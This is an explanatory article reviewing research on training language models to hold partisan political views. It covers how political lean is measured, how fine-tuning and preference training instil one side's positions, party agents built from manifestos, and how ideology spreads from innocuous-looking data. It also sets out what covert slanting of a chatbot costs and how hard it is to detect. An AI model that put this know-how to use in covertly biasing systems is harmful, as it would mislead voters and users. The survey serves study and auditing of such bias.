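# Training AI systems to hold partisan moral and political views, and the risk of biased agents in conflict

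## What does it mean to indoctrinate an AI system, and how is its politics measured?

Indoctrinating an AI system means deliberately training or instructing it to favour one group's contested moral or political positions. The group may be a party, company, church, movement or state. Research on the subject deals mainly with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because people ask them political questions and developers can easily change their answers.

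Suppose two rival parties each train a copy of the same language model, and a voter asks both copies whether the state should tax high incomes more than low ones. The left party's copy agrees, citing fairness, while the right party's copy disagrees and writes about enterprise and limited government. The original model lists arguments for both sides and adds that it has no opinions. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) did something similar in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* They trained left and right versions of two models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Meta's small Llama 3.2, on a few dozen example answers at most. They also put fixed instructions before every question, which named "social justice, equality, inclusivity" for the left versions and "individual responsibility, family values, limited government, and patriotism" for the right ones. They then tested every version on 105 statements,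 including one that high incomes should bear higher taxes, and scored agreement with that statement as a left answer.

Developers train every commercial chatbot to follow some values, such as refusing to help with a poisoning. Nearly all political groups share that norm, so teaching it to a chatbot doesn't favor any of them. Indoctrination means training a system in partisan ethics, the moral positions that one group holds and rival groups reject. The line between shared and partisan values is not sharp. For example, Wachter and colleagues want a model to present several political viewpoints but make an exception for hate speech, and parties disagree about what counts as hate speech.

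### Where a group can put its views in

A language model takes text and computes how likely each possible next fragment is. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine those probabilities.

In pretraining, the first stage, developers adjust the model's weights until it predicts very large amounts of text well. Whoever selects that text determines how common each argument is in it, often without considering politics. Wachter and colleagues point out that GPT-3's training data included the English Wikipedia, whose authors are mostly men in the United States. A model that has only been pretrained continues any text in the same manner, so it extends a socialist pamphlet with more socialist argument and a sermon with more preaching.

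Fine-tuning is further training of the finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, usually questions paired with the desired answers. A party that wants a certain answer on taxes can write several versions of that answer and train the model on them. In preference training, raters see two answers to the same question and mark the better one, and the training makes the model more likely to give similar answers. A group can introduce its views by choosing the raters or writing the rules they follow.

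The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator gives a model before the user's messages. It doesn't change the model's weights, the operator can rewrite it in a minute, and the user often never sees it, but it can have a large effect. Wachter and colleagues attribute most of the political shift in their left and right versions to the system prompts, so their experiment shows little about how much politics training put into the weights.

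Some stages are open to more people than others. Few organisations can pay for pretraining. Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it, and some companies sell fine-tuning of models whose weights they don't release, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5. Any business that builds a product on someone else's model can write a system prompt.

### Words, conduct and aims

A group can change what a system says, what it does, or what it aims at, and changing one does not necessarily change the others. The answer to the voter's tax question is something the system says. An agent is an AI system that also takes actions, such as searching, writing code or choosing among people. An agent that sorts applications for a tax rebate can favour some applicants without writing anything political. A system has an aim when it chooses its actions for their effect on some outcome, including in situations that nobody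 listed in advance. A system that aimed at low taxes would look for ways to bring them about, which might include keeping quiet about taxes.

A political lean is a measured tendency of a system's answers or choices to favour one side. Most measurements cover only a system's words, not its actions. In *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, systems were less consistent on everyday queries than across questionnaire items, possibly because the wording of the items reveals what is being tested. This is a reason not to infer a system's conduct from its questionnaire answers.

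A model may also acquire a political lean that nobody intended. A model trained on general internet text can get the same score as one that a party trained on its manifesto, so the score alone can't show whether the lean was deliberate. To find out, an investigator needs the training examples, the instructions to raters and the system prompt. A voter who asks about tax gets the same answer in both cases, but the remedy differs because a developer can correct an unintended lean, whereas a party would defend one it had instilled.

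Political questionnaires mix factual claims with value judgements. Evidence can count against the prediction that a higher top tax rate would drive investment abroad, but investment figures can't settle whether the rich owe the poor more than they now pay. In the inventory of Wachter and colleagues, agreeing that people in need are usually poor because of laziness or lack of willpower counts as a right-wing answer, and agreeing that more government spending benefits society counts as a left-wing one. Both statements are largely claims about cause and effect, so a model trained only on sound economics would still receive a political score from them.

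### Means and ends

Concern about partisan AI predates today's chatbots. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, debated the economist Robin Hanson about what would happen if a single project built an AI far more capable than people. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that responsible builders do not make an AI that values "a bag of things that the programmers think are good ideas", and his examples included libertarianism and socialism.

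Yudkowsky had given the argument in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic. It begins with the first communists, whom he describes as mostly idealists. They expected a revolution to make labourers happier, richer and less overworked. In decision theory terms, their choice combined an empirical belief (communism will have these results) with a value judgement (these results are better than the present state of things). The belief turned out to be false, and a person who learns this can stop supporting communism without changing the value judgement.

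An AI built with communism as its fixed goal may well learn that the policy makes people miserable. Yudkowsky expects a capable system to correct its builders' factual errors, just as an AI built before Copernicus could have worked out that the Earth orbits the Sun if its builders had given it sound rules of inference. But learning about the misery would not change how the AI acts, because its builders programmed means instead of ends. They wrote in the decision but left out the reasoning that could have revised it. Yudkowsky compares this to chess, where a programmer who wants a machine that plays better than he does has to program a search for winning moves, since a list of his own favourite moves would yield a machine no better than himself.

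This argument works well against a party that wants low taxes because it expects them to produce growth. It works less well against a party that regards taxation as theft whatever the growth figures are, because for that party the policy is itself the goal. The argument also assumes that a system's builders write down its goal, which nobody does for a language model. Only experiment can show whether a model fine-tuned on a party's tax answers will abandon the position when a user supplies contrary evidence.

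Yudkowsky proposed to keep the builders' personal philosophies out of an AI by deriving its values from what the whole human species would want on reflection. Hanson objected, in the comments on *What I Think, If Not Why*, that even a value this abstract is still the builder's own, and that many people would treat an attempt to impose it on the world as an act of war. Yudkowsky answered that someone who cuts a pie into equal shares is not morally equivalent to someone who takes the whole pie, even though both act on what they value. That seems right about the pie, but it leaves open what the builder should do about people who dispute the shares.

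### Questionnaires and forced choices

Nobody has a direct test of a language model's goals, but researchers can easily collect its answers, often with a questionnaire made for people.

The Political Compass Test, an online quiz, is a popular way to measure a model's politics. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a set of 62 propositions on the economy, personal values, religion, sex and other topics. Respondents answer each one with "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers gives a position on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian, each running from −10 to 10. The website does not publish the weights, so *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), a study in 14 languages, had to reconstruct the scoring rule, with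 an error of about 0.003 points. The study lists the test's Western design and thin coverage of current issues among its limitations.

Researchers who use the test know most of this. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) concedes that fixed choices reduce complex beliefs to a few dimensions, but defends the test as a consistent way to compare many models. It also cites work by David Rozado, who found that models lean in the same direction on a range of questionnaires.

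Language models do not always choose one of the test's options. Of the 12 studies that Röttger and colleagues found using the test on language models, 10 added instructions meant to make the model pick one. In their own experiment, Röttger and colleagues first gave the 62 propositions to ten models without such instructions. Each prompt asked for the model's opinion on a proposition, such as "The rich are too highly taxed", and listed the four options. One version of GPT-3.5 picked an option for only one of the 62 propositions, so the test could not measure its politics without the added instructions.

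They then added to the prompt that the model had to pick one of the four options "or I will lose my job". The same version of GPT-3.5, with identical weights, now picked an option in 61 of 62 cases (98.4%), and the test placed it on the libertarian left.

How far left the model scored depended on the wording of the opening question, which Röttger and colleagues paraphrased in ten ways. The model scored −1.5 on the economic axis and −1.9 on the social axis when asked how it "perceives" the propositions, but −3.2 and −4.4 when told to state its opinion. These two positions are about three units apart, further than the website placed Joe Biden from Donald Trump in 2020. On 23 of the 62 propositions, the model agreed under one paraphrase and disagreed under another.

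Röttger and colleagues argue that the side a model takes when a tester forces it to choose is poor evidence about the model. That is a fair objection to GPT-3.5's exact coordinates, but a weaker one to the direction of its lean, since all ten paraphrases put the model in the same quadrant, and random choices would be unlikely to do that. The unforced answers are not plainly neutral either. The researchers read 100 responses that had picked no valid option, drawn evenly from the ten models. Nearly all included a disclaimer about having no opinions, yet 22 argued for one side only, while 63 argued for both and 6 refused to answer.

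Some of a model's apparent political leaning may come from the form of the statements. Acquiescence bias is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content, and *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of around 10% for its size in people. If a questionnaire contains more left-leaning statements than right-leaning ones, a respondent that agrees with everything comes out on the left. The review by Röttger and colleagues notes that when Jochen Hartmann and colleagues negated the propositions of the Political Compass Test, GPT-3.5 stayed in the libertarian left but moved substantially towards the centre.

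### What else moves the score

Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, looked for other influences on scores. They tested four small open models (Llama 3, Mistral, Falcon and Gemma) using the ten paraphrases from the earlier study and two values for each of three settings that control how a program picks words from the model's probabilities. They also fine-tuned each model on eight datasets, one political and one neutral for each of four ordinary tasks, such as summarising texts or answering questions. This came to 2,880 planned runs of the questionnaire, of which 2,693 produced a complete result. For each factor, they tested whether scores differed between its values by more than the variation within each value would explain.

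Fine-tuning and the phrasing of the prompt both changed the scores, while the settings that control how a model picks words had little effect. Kamal and colleagues were surprised that fine-tuning on neutral data shifted the scores about as often as fine-tuning on political data. All eight datasets significantly shifted Mistral's scores on both axes. For Llama 3 and Falcon, all four neutral datasets shifted the social score, compared with three of the four political ones. A second quiz, the 8 Values test, gave broadly similar results. The researchers observe that people do not change their politics after reading mathematical formulae, and conclude that such tests may not be valid measures of bias in a model.

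Their tally records only whether a score moved reliably, not how far or in which direction, so it doesn't show that the content makes no difference. On the classification task, for example, the shift in Gemma's social score fell short of the researchers' threshold for significance with neutral data but was well past it with political data. It is also unclear why neutral data moves the score at all. The questionnaire may be a poor measure, or any fine-tuning may disturb the earlier training that kept a model's political answers guarded, in which case the questionnaire detects a real change. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Because neutral data can move the score, anyone who fine-tunes a model on party material and sees its compass position move cannot attribute the move to the material without comparing the model to a second copy fine-tuned on neutral text.

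### Rating open answers

Researchers can instead let the model write freely and then rate what it wrote. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) uses multiple choice because the numbers are easy to compare, and open text because it is closer to how people use an assistant.

Someone or something has to do the rating. Wachter and colleagues asked each of their six models how far it agreed with each of the 105 statements, and used another language model to sort the replies into four grades of agreement plus "prefer not to answer". The sorting model judged only the degree of agreement. It never had to decide what is left or right, which was meant to keep its own lean out of the result. The researchers then applied item response theory, a method from educational testing that places respondents and questions on one scale. The probability that a model avoids statement $i$ is

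$$P_i(\theta)=\frac{e^{\alpha_i(\theta-\beta_i)}}{1+e^{\alpha_i(\theta-\beta_i)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the model's position on the scale, $\beta_i$ is the position at which avoidance and an answer are equally likely, and $\alpha_i$ expresses how sharply the statement separates models that avoid from models that answer. (The paper prints a minus sign in the denominator. The standard formula has a plus, and with a minus the result would not be a probability.) A second stage uses a related formula for the steps between the four grades, and estimates a left-right position from those replies that took a stance.

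The unmodified models took no position on most of the statements. GPT-3.5 avoided 92.55% of them and Llama 3.2 avoided 55.02%. The left and right versions of GPT-3.5 avoided 0.42% and 1.66%, and those of Llama 3.2 avoided 3.54% and 12.56%. Wachter and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models are much less ideological than earlier studies claimed.

The avoidance figures are useful, but they don't fully support the conclusion. GPT-3.5 avoided 92.55% of the 105 statements, which leaves about eight in each pass through the inventory, and its left-right estimate is based on only those eight. A model that rarely takes a stance may still lean when it does take one, or in the arguments it selects while abstaining. The scale is also relative, because the researchers anchored it with their own left and right versions, and the people who checked the politics of those versions knew which was which.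 Both unmodified models are now old, and later tests by newspapers and universities cover their successors.

*Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found the same difficulty in measuring gender bias. One Mistral model had the highest bias score of all the models tested when it chose from a list (16.4%), and the lowest when it answered freely (1.4%). The study warns that if a rating model classifies doubtful replies as "unknown", the measured bias will fall whether or not the underlying bias is lower. *Navigating the digital spectrum* also found that automated judges did not agree reliably on subjective properties of a text.

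*Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) gets usable answers by placing many of a human respondent's survey answers before the question. The model then continues the pattern with a yes or a no, so the prompt needs no threats about lost jobs. Repeating this with respondents sampled from a representative population avoids priming the model towards one person's politics. The method separates a model's ability to follow the format from its political leaning. However, ordinary users don't begin conversations with a page of survey answers, and the paper cautions that a model with a low bias score under these conditions may still be biased without them.

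Studies differ on which way forced choices distort the result. Among those that *GYROval* reviews, one found that models' choices become closer to random once the tester corrects for the order and labels of the options. Another found that cultural leanings were stronger in free answers, and a third found little difference between formats. Röttger and colleagues therefore recommend making claims about particular uses rather than about a model's politics in general. For the tax question, that would mean asking in the words voters use, in many phrasings, and reporting the share of non-answers separately from the lean of the answers.

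## How is a language model trained to take one political side?

A political party that wants to train a chatbot to defend its tax policy needs a list of positions, hundreds or thousands of questions with the answers it wants, a model whose weights it can change, and a way to test the result. Writing the answers used to be the slow part, but another language model can now do it. In each of the main experiments on partisan training, a language model wrote or reworded most of the data.

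The party first has to choose its positions and how to convey them to the writing model. It can give a label, such as "right-leaning", or supply a manifesto, speeches or social media posts. A label is quick, but the chatbot then learns the writing model's version of right-leaning views, which may differ from the party's. A manifesto lets the party control the content, but it won't cover every question voters ask.

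The writing model turns this material into questions with answers. The format matters because a model learns the form of its training examples along with their content. Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) found in *PoliTune* that fine-tuning on questions and answers moved a model's Political Compass position more efficiently than fine-tuning on plain political text.

In supervised fine-tuning, the training program computes the probability the model assigns to the desired answer to each question, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that answer more probable. In the experiments below, the program went through the full set of questions two to five times. Most of the experimenters saved money by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers that the program adds to them.

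Finally, the party asks the model questions that were not in the training data and compares its answers with the original model's. A careful tester also trains a second copy on neutral or opposing answers, because Kamal and colleagues found that neutral data can also shift political scores.

### A thousand answers on one topic

Chen, He and colleagues ran the founding experiment in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (2024). They started with Pew Research Center survey questions on six topics: crime and guns, the economy and inequality, gender and sexuality, immigration, race, and science. For each topic, they showed OpenAI's GPT-4 five randomly chosen questions, asked it for 20 more, and discarded any whose wording was too close to an existing question. They repeated this until they had about 1,000 questions per topic.

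GPT-4 then wrote a left-wing and a right-wing answer to every question, each under 100 words, following instructions to convey one side's values without naming the side. On whether schools should arm teachers, for example, the left-wing answer recommends gun control, while the right-wing answer would let teachers choose to be armed after training and a psychological evaluation. Neither answer mentions a party, so someone skimming the data might not notice a slant.

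To score a model, Chen and colleagues had it answer the questions and used GPT-4 to label each answer left, neutral or right. The score is the share of right-leaning answers minus the share of left-leaning ones, so it runs from −1 (all left) to +1 (all right). Three human annotators agreed with GPT-4's labels fairly well (0.70 to 0.73 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Before any partisan training, the four models they scored leaned left on most topics. GPT-3.5, for example, scored −0.85 on gender and −0.11 on crime.

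In the main experiment, the researchers trained twelve copies each of GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with seven billion weights. Each copy learned about 1,000 answers from one political side on one topic. The researchers removed training questions that also touched on another topic, so that the training data for immigration included nothing about race, for example. The table gives the scores of the copies that learned the right's answers on immigration.

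| Topic tested | GPT-3.5 before | GPT-3.5 after | Llama-2-7B before | Llama-2-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | −0.29 | 0.87 | −0.02 | 0.88 |
| Crime and guns | −0.11 | 0.64 | −0.06 | −0.25 |
| Economy and inequality | −0.78 | 0.62 | −0.66 | −0.18 |
| Gender and sexuality | −0.85 | 0.40 | −0.78 | −0.08 |
| Race | −0.82 | 0.53 | −0.83 | −0.19 |
| Science | −0.52 | 0.16 | 0.00 | −0.06 |

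Both models almost completely learned the topic they were trained on. Whichever of the six topics GPT-3.5 was trained on, it also moved to the right of zero on the other five. The choice of topic often made little difference. GPT-3.5's score on the economy rose by 1.72 after training on the economy, and by 1.40 to 1.62 after training on another topic. Its score on science rose slightly more after training on crime (1.02) than after training on science (0.94). One likely reason is that the science answers meant to be right-wing were mild. GPT-4, which had written them, classified only 35% as right-wing and 64% as neutral.

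Training a model on one side's answers about a single issue often moves it towards that side on other issues, but not always. The effect was less consistent in Llama-2-7B. After training on the right's answers about immigration, it moved towards the right on the economy, gender and race but slightly towards the left on crime and science.

Training on the left's answers produced smaller shifts, mostly because the models had little room to move. On the economy, GPT-3.5 went from −0.78 to −1.00, the end of the scale. The left copies also serve as a comparison for the right copies because both saw the same questions. The general effects of fine-tuning should be about equal in both, so a gap between them must come from the answers. On science, a topic absent from their training data, the left and right copies of GPT-3.5 trained on immigration scored −0.60 and 0.16. This gap is better evidence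 of political views spreading to other topics than the change from the original model, which could include general effects of fine-tuning.

Chen and colleagues also tried smaller amounts of partisan data, on Llama-2-7B only. They trained it on answers about gender and tested it on the economy, immigration and race. A hundred right-leaning answers moved it substantially to the right on the economy and race but had almost no effect on immigration. A hundred left-leaning answers moved its immigration score left, from near zero to about −0.7. In another test they mixed 1,000 partisan answers into a general-purpose set of 52,000 examples, and the model still shifted considerably. Slanted data can therefore matter even when it makes up only about 2% of a large training set.

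GPT-4 both wrote the training answers and graded the results, so the models might only have learned phrases that GPT-4 recognises as partisan. To check this, the researchers gave the trained models the Political Compass Test, scored by its usual rules, and also had Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet grade the answers. The shifts went in the same directions. A bigger concern is that the researchers prompted the models for a response that "reflects a distinct political ideology" and told them to state their position clearly. The scores therefore show which side a model takes when told to take one. The prompt was the same before and after training, so the change is real, but it might be weaker when a voter simply asks about taxes.

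Some later work keeps the basic method but changes the training data. For example, *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) examines how a political lean spreads from data that looks harmless. Other researchers have changed the training method or tried to instill views more specific than "left" or "right".

### Training on pairs of answers

Supervised fine-tuning makes the party's answer more probable but doesn't directly penalise any particular alternative. The chatbot may still be quite likely to answer the tax question by saying there are arguments on both sides. Preference training uses pairs of answers, so the party can mark its own answer as preferred and the even-handed one as rejected.

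The older way of doing this takes two steps. Developers train a separate reward model to predict which answer raters prefer, then use reinforcement learning to make the chatbot produce answers with high predicted rewards. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that developers can skip the reward model. The older method assumes that the probability of a rater preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. It also penalises the chatbot for drifting away from its starting point, with a number $\beta$ setting the strength of the penalty. Under these assumptions, the reward $r$ for an answer $y$ to a question $x$ has a simple relation to the best possible chatbot $\pi$:

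$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the chatbot gives the answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability under the starting model. $Z(x)$ is very hard to compute, but it depends only on the question. It is therefore the same for both answers in a pair and cancels out when one subtracts their rewards. That leaves a loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, which contains only probabilities the program can compute:

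$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\,[g(y_w)-g(y_l)]\bigr),\qquad g(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The function $g$ is an answer's gain in log-probability since training began.

Before training, both gains are zero, so the loss is $-\log\sigma(0)=-\log 0.5\approx 0.693$. Suppose that $\beta=0.1$ and that training raises the log-probability of the party's tax answer by 5 and lowers that of the even-handed answer by 5. The difference between the gains is then 10. Multiplying it by $\beta$ gives 1, so the loss falls to $-\log\sigma(1)\approx 0.313$. A gain of 5 makes the whole answer about 148 times as probable, but if the answer has 100 text fragments, each fragment becomes only about 5% more probable on average.

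As the loss falls, the pair has less influence on training. Rafailov and colleagues show that each pair's effect on the weights is proportional to $\sigma$ applied to the difference between the rejected answer's implied reward and the preferred answer's (rejected minus preferred). In the tax example this factor falls from 0.5 to about 0.27, so training concentrates on pairs that the model still gets wrong. A larger $\beta$ makes the factor shrink earlier, which keeps the finished model closer to the original. With $\beta=0.5$, the same two gains would reduce the loss to 0.007.

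The loss depends only on the difference between the gains, so it can fall while the party's own answer becomes less probable, if the probability of the rejected answer falls by a larger factor. And because the formula measures gains from the starting model, a low loss doesn't guarantee that the party's answer becomes the more likely one. If the original chatbot was a million times more likely to give the even-handed answer, gains of +5 for the party's answer and −5 for the even-handed one shift the ratio by a factor of about 22,000, which leaves the even-handed answer about 45 times more likely.

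Agiza and colleagues applied the method to politics. They took right-wing posts from Truth Social, a platform with a conservative audience, and left-wing posts from political forums on Reddit. Llama 3 70B, a large open model, rated the posts from 0 to 3 to filter out those that were not political or were from the wrong side. For each remaining post, it wrote an instruction that the post could answer, then a new answer for the desired side and another for the opposing side. In one right-wing pair, the question is how the model checks its sources on geopolitical history. The preferred answer names the Heritage Foundation, the Cato Institute, Fox News and Breitbart, and the rejected answer names the New York Times, the Washington Post and the BBC.

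This produced 2,800 right-wing and 2,300 left-wing pairs, and larger sets of 9,000 and 11,000 examples that used social media posts as answers. Agiza and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, on a single graphics processor (GPU) with $\beta$ set to 0.1. The models moved in the intended direction on the Political Compass Test and in GPT-4's ratings. The ratings are weaker evidence because they rest on five prompts, one of which the paper lists twice. Three of the others ask about the Republican Party, Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders, subjects that would be common in political posts.

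The paper's sample answers suggest that training on pairs also improved the models' writing. A model trained on the raw posts answered in lower-case fragments, while the version trained on pairs gave a full argument. Mistral, trained on raw left-wing posts, described itself as a libertarian and then broke off with "can't afford it". But a language model wrote the answers in the pairs, and these cleaner answers might have improved the writing even without preference training.

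### Five neighbouring positions

Left and right are broad categories, and a faction within a party would want a model whose views are distinct from those of the party's other factions. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) tried to train such models in *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, using five positions defined by United States politics: progressive left, left wing, centre, right wing and conservative right.

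The researchers built their data from 250,760 statements by 447 politicians. They scored each politician from 0 (left) to 1 (right) using records of who co-sponsored whose bills in Congress, so members who sponsored the same bills got similar scores. They then divided the scale into five groups. OpenAI's GPT-4o reworded the statements as first-person opinions and wrote a matching question for each. The training also included filling gaps in party manifestos, ranking statements by their closeness to a position, and identifying the subject of a bill. Each model first learned a broad side (left, centre or right). Those on the left and right were then trained on one of the two positions within their side.

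Paschalides and colleagues compared models trained to hold a political position with untrained models whose prompt named the position, using Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Microsoft's smaller Phi-2. On the Political Compass Test, the prompted progressive-left models scored 2.44 points away from the centre models, and the trained ones scored 7.38 points away. Neighbouring positions remained hard to tell apart. Trained progressive-left and left-wing models were about one point apart on the economic axis, and the two right-hand positions were just under two points apart. Neither gap was statistically significant. Adding the position's name to a trained model's prompt made little difference.

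In a further test, the researchers asked the models whether they would co-sponsor each of 1,000 bills, then placed the models on the same scale as the politicians. Trained models came closer than prompted ones to the average real politician in only 8 of 15 comparisons (one of five for Phi-2, three for Mistral and four for Llama 3), so the figures don't support the researchers' conclusion that training was consistently better. Prompting did exaggerate the moderate positions. In all three models, the prompted "left wing" version voted further left than real left-wing politicians, and the prompted "right wing" version further right than real right-wing ones. Training corrected this in Mistral and Llama 3, though not reliably in Phi-2. The prompt also gave each sponsor's party, so a model could have done fairly well by backing its own side's bills whatever they contained.

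### Agents built from manifestos

*Digital Pantheon* (Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel, 2026) simulates the coalition talks that followed the 2019 election in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium. Its party agents negotiate with each other, so they have to defend their positions against opponents, which a partisan chatbot that only answers questions never has to do.

Van Mulders and colleagues started with the parties' manifestos. For each passage, Gemma 3, an open Google model with 27 billion weights, generated questions a citizen might ask and reworded the party's policy as an assistant's first-person reply. For every such preferred answer, it also generated a rejected one that either argued from an opposing ideology or declined to take a side. The researchers then trained a version of Gemma 3 for each party, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with preference training.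 They added preference training because they expected a model with only supervised fine-tuning to return to neutral answers under pressure.

The agents also used retrieval, in which a program searched the party's manifesto for passages relevant to the discussion and inserted up to five into the prompt before the agent spoke. Agents for the nationalist N-VA, the Christian democratic CD&V and the liberal Open Vld negotiated over 22 policy areas in four rounds. A copy of the N-VA's model, instructed to act as a neutral broker, drafted the agreements.

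Over three runs, the N-VA accounted for 40% of the influence that the researchers could trace to a party, CD&V for 32% and Open Vld for 28%. Their seats in parliament follow the same order. But the N-VA's model also served as the broker that wrote the agreement, so it's hard to say how much of the party's lead came from its negotiating agent. The researchers had switched to a party-trained broker because an untrained one favoured moderate parties in early tests.

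The manifestos controlled the agents less tightly than the design intended. Another language model traced each provision to its source and found no manifesto origin for 28.9% of them, including a target of spending 1.15% of national product on education. The tracing is uncertain because nobody had checked a sample of the labels against human experts. When the researchers compared the provisions with the coalition agreement that the real parties signed in 2019, they found 10% fully present, 36% partly present and 54% absent.

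*Digital Pantheon* shows that a small team can build a separate agent for each of several parties on consumer hardware. Van Mulders and colleagues leave a comparison with prompted and untrained agents to future work, so the paper doesn't show that the training was necessary. Retrieval alone might have produced much the same negotiation.

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) models Swiss lawmakers as agents that look up their own parliamentary records from 2003 to 2023 in a structured database, and combines the agents into a "digital twin" of each party. The paper presents these twins as a way to consult and audit parties. Someone with other aims could give an assistant the same kind of database but leave out whatever embarrasses the party.

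### Cost, durability and visibility

| Route | What the group needs | How long the lean lasts | What a user can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | A few sentences | Until the operator rewrites the prompt | Usually nothing |
| Supervised fine-tuning | From about 100 to a few thousand answers, and one or two GPUs or a paid service | At least until someone trains the model again | Only the answers |
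| Preference training | Two or three thousand pairs and one GPU | At least until someone trains the model again | Only the answers |
| Selecting pretraining text | A full pretraining run | Possibly through later training | Nothing, unless the developer describes the text |
| Controlling searched sources | A set of documents and a search program | Until someone changes the documents | The sources, if the product cites them, but not the omissions |

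Almost any organised group could afford the cheaper training methods. Paschalides and colleagues trained on one GPU with 16 gigabytes of memory, and Chen and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's paid service.

Wachter and colleagues attributed most of the political shift in their models to system prompts, whereas Paschalides and colleagues found prompts weak compared with training. This may be because Paschalides and colleagues chose models not yet fine-tuned for specific tasks, which tend to follow instructions poorly. A party that starts with a finished commercial chatbot might get most of what it wants from a paragraph of instructions, though perhaps with the exaggeration seen in the bill test.

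The table's entries on durability rest on much less evidence than those on cost. The training experiments measured a model's lean after training but did not then retrain the model on neutral data to see whether the lean survived. In the 1-to-50 mixture, partisan examples still gave the model a lean when it learned them alongside ordinary ones, but this does not show whether later neutral training would remove it. *Propaganda is All You Need* (Kronlund-Drouault, 2024) hypothesizes, with few supporting measurements, that training on plain text changes a model more deeply than preference training, which it compares to role-play. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) argues that the training that makes a chatbot appear neutral is shallow and leaves partisan structure intact. If that is right, retraining a party's chatbot to be neutral may hide its lean without removing it.

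A user is unlikely to detect any of these methods from a single conversation. A system prompt is readable text that an operator could publish or an auditor could demand. Fine-tuning changes only the model's weights, so an auditor without the training data has to infer the lean from many answers, and that is hard to measure well. Retrieval is the easiest method for a user to check when the product lists its sources. A voter has some reason to be suspicious if an answer on taxes cites only one party's think tanks.

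### From answers to actions

Nearly all of these results concern what a model writes when asked for its opinion. The bill test and the Flemish negotiation come closer to measuring conduct, but the model's actions in both were still text in a simulation. Preference training on pairs like the right-wing one about sources can make a model write that it relies on Fox News and Breitbart. Only a test with a working search tool could show whether an agent with the same training would open those sites first when asked to research a tax question.

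The tests also give little evidence of how firmly a model holds its new position. Chen and colleagues did not argue with their models or show them contrary evidence. The Flemish agents faced opponents, but the analysis traced where the provisions came from and didn't measure whether an agent gave way to a better argument.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to today's largest models. The open models in these experiments had between 1.6 and 27 billion weights, and GPT-3.5 is several generations old. Chen and colleagues report that larger models shifted further. GPT-3.5 shifted most, followed by Llama 2 with 13 billion weights, Llama 2 with 7 billion, and the much older GPT-2 XL. But only the two Llama models had the same original training data, and the researchers assumed that GPT-3.5 was the largest because OpenAI hadn't published its size. The only fair comparison is therefore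 between the two Llama models, which is a narrow basis for predictions about much larger ones. A more capable model might generalise faster from a hundred partisan answers, or its more extensive earlier training might make it harder to shift.

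## Why does training on one topic shift a model's views on others?

Training a chatbot on answers about tax may also change its answers about policing, schools or race. Chen and colleagues found that political shifts spread this way, but their training answers took sides on openly political issues such as immigration. Robert Graham, Edward Stevinson and Yariv Barsheshat tested milder data in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (July 2026). They fine-tuned models on small sets of measured answers about economics, music, workplace policy or food safety, then asked about unrelated subjects. Apart from one deliberately false food-safety set, the answers were factually defensible. The researchers use the term "ideological generalisation" for the spread of a political shift to topics absent from the training data.

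### From tax policy to criminal justice

The largest datasets start from 200 economics questions, each with a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer in dry academic prose. One question is about the best tax base for raising revenue. The right-leaning answer favours taxing consumption, because taxes on capital and high incomes discourage investment. The left-leaning answer favours taxing capital income and wealth, because the rich own most of both. The balanced answer weighs efficiency, fairness and administrative cost. The researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, on each set of answers, going through the data four times.

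Their first measure, breadth, is the number of topics on which a copy's answers shift. Another instance of GPT-4.1 scores each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left). Each model answers each question several times, and the shift on that question is the fine-tuned copy's average score minus the original model's. If the original's answers on prison sentences averaged 0.55 and the copy's averaged 0.25, the shift would be −0.30, a move to the right. The researchers average the shifts within each topic and count the topics where the average reliably differs from zero.

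The right-economics copy moved right on all ten political and cultural topics, by between 0.13 (cultural taste) and 0.32 (criminal justice). The left-economics copy moved left on all ten, by between 0.15 and 0.23. On economics questions held back from training, the right-economics copy moved right by 0.23 and the left-economics copy moved left by 0.26. The right-economics copy therefore moved at least as far on criminal justice as on economics. Both copies trained on the same questions, so the difference between them comes from the answers they were trained on.

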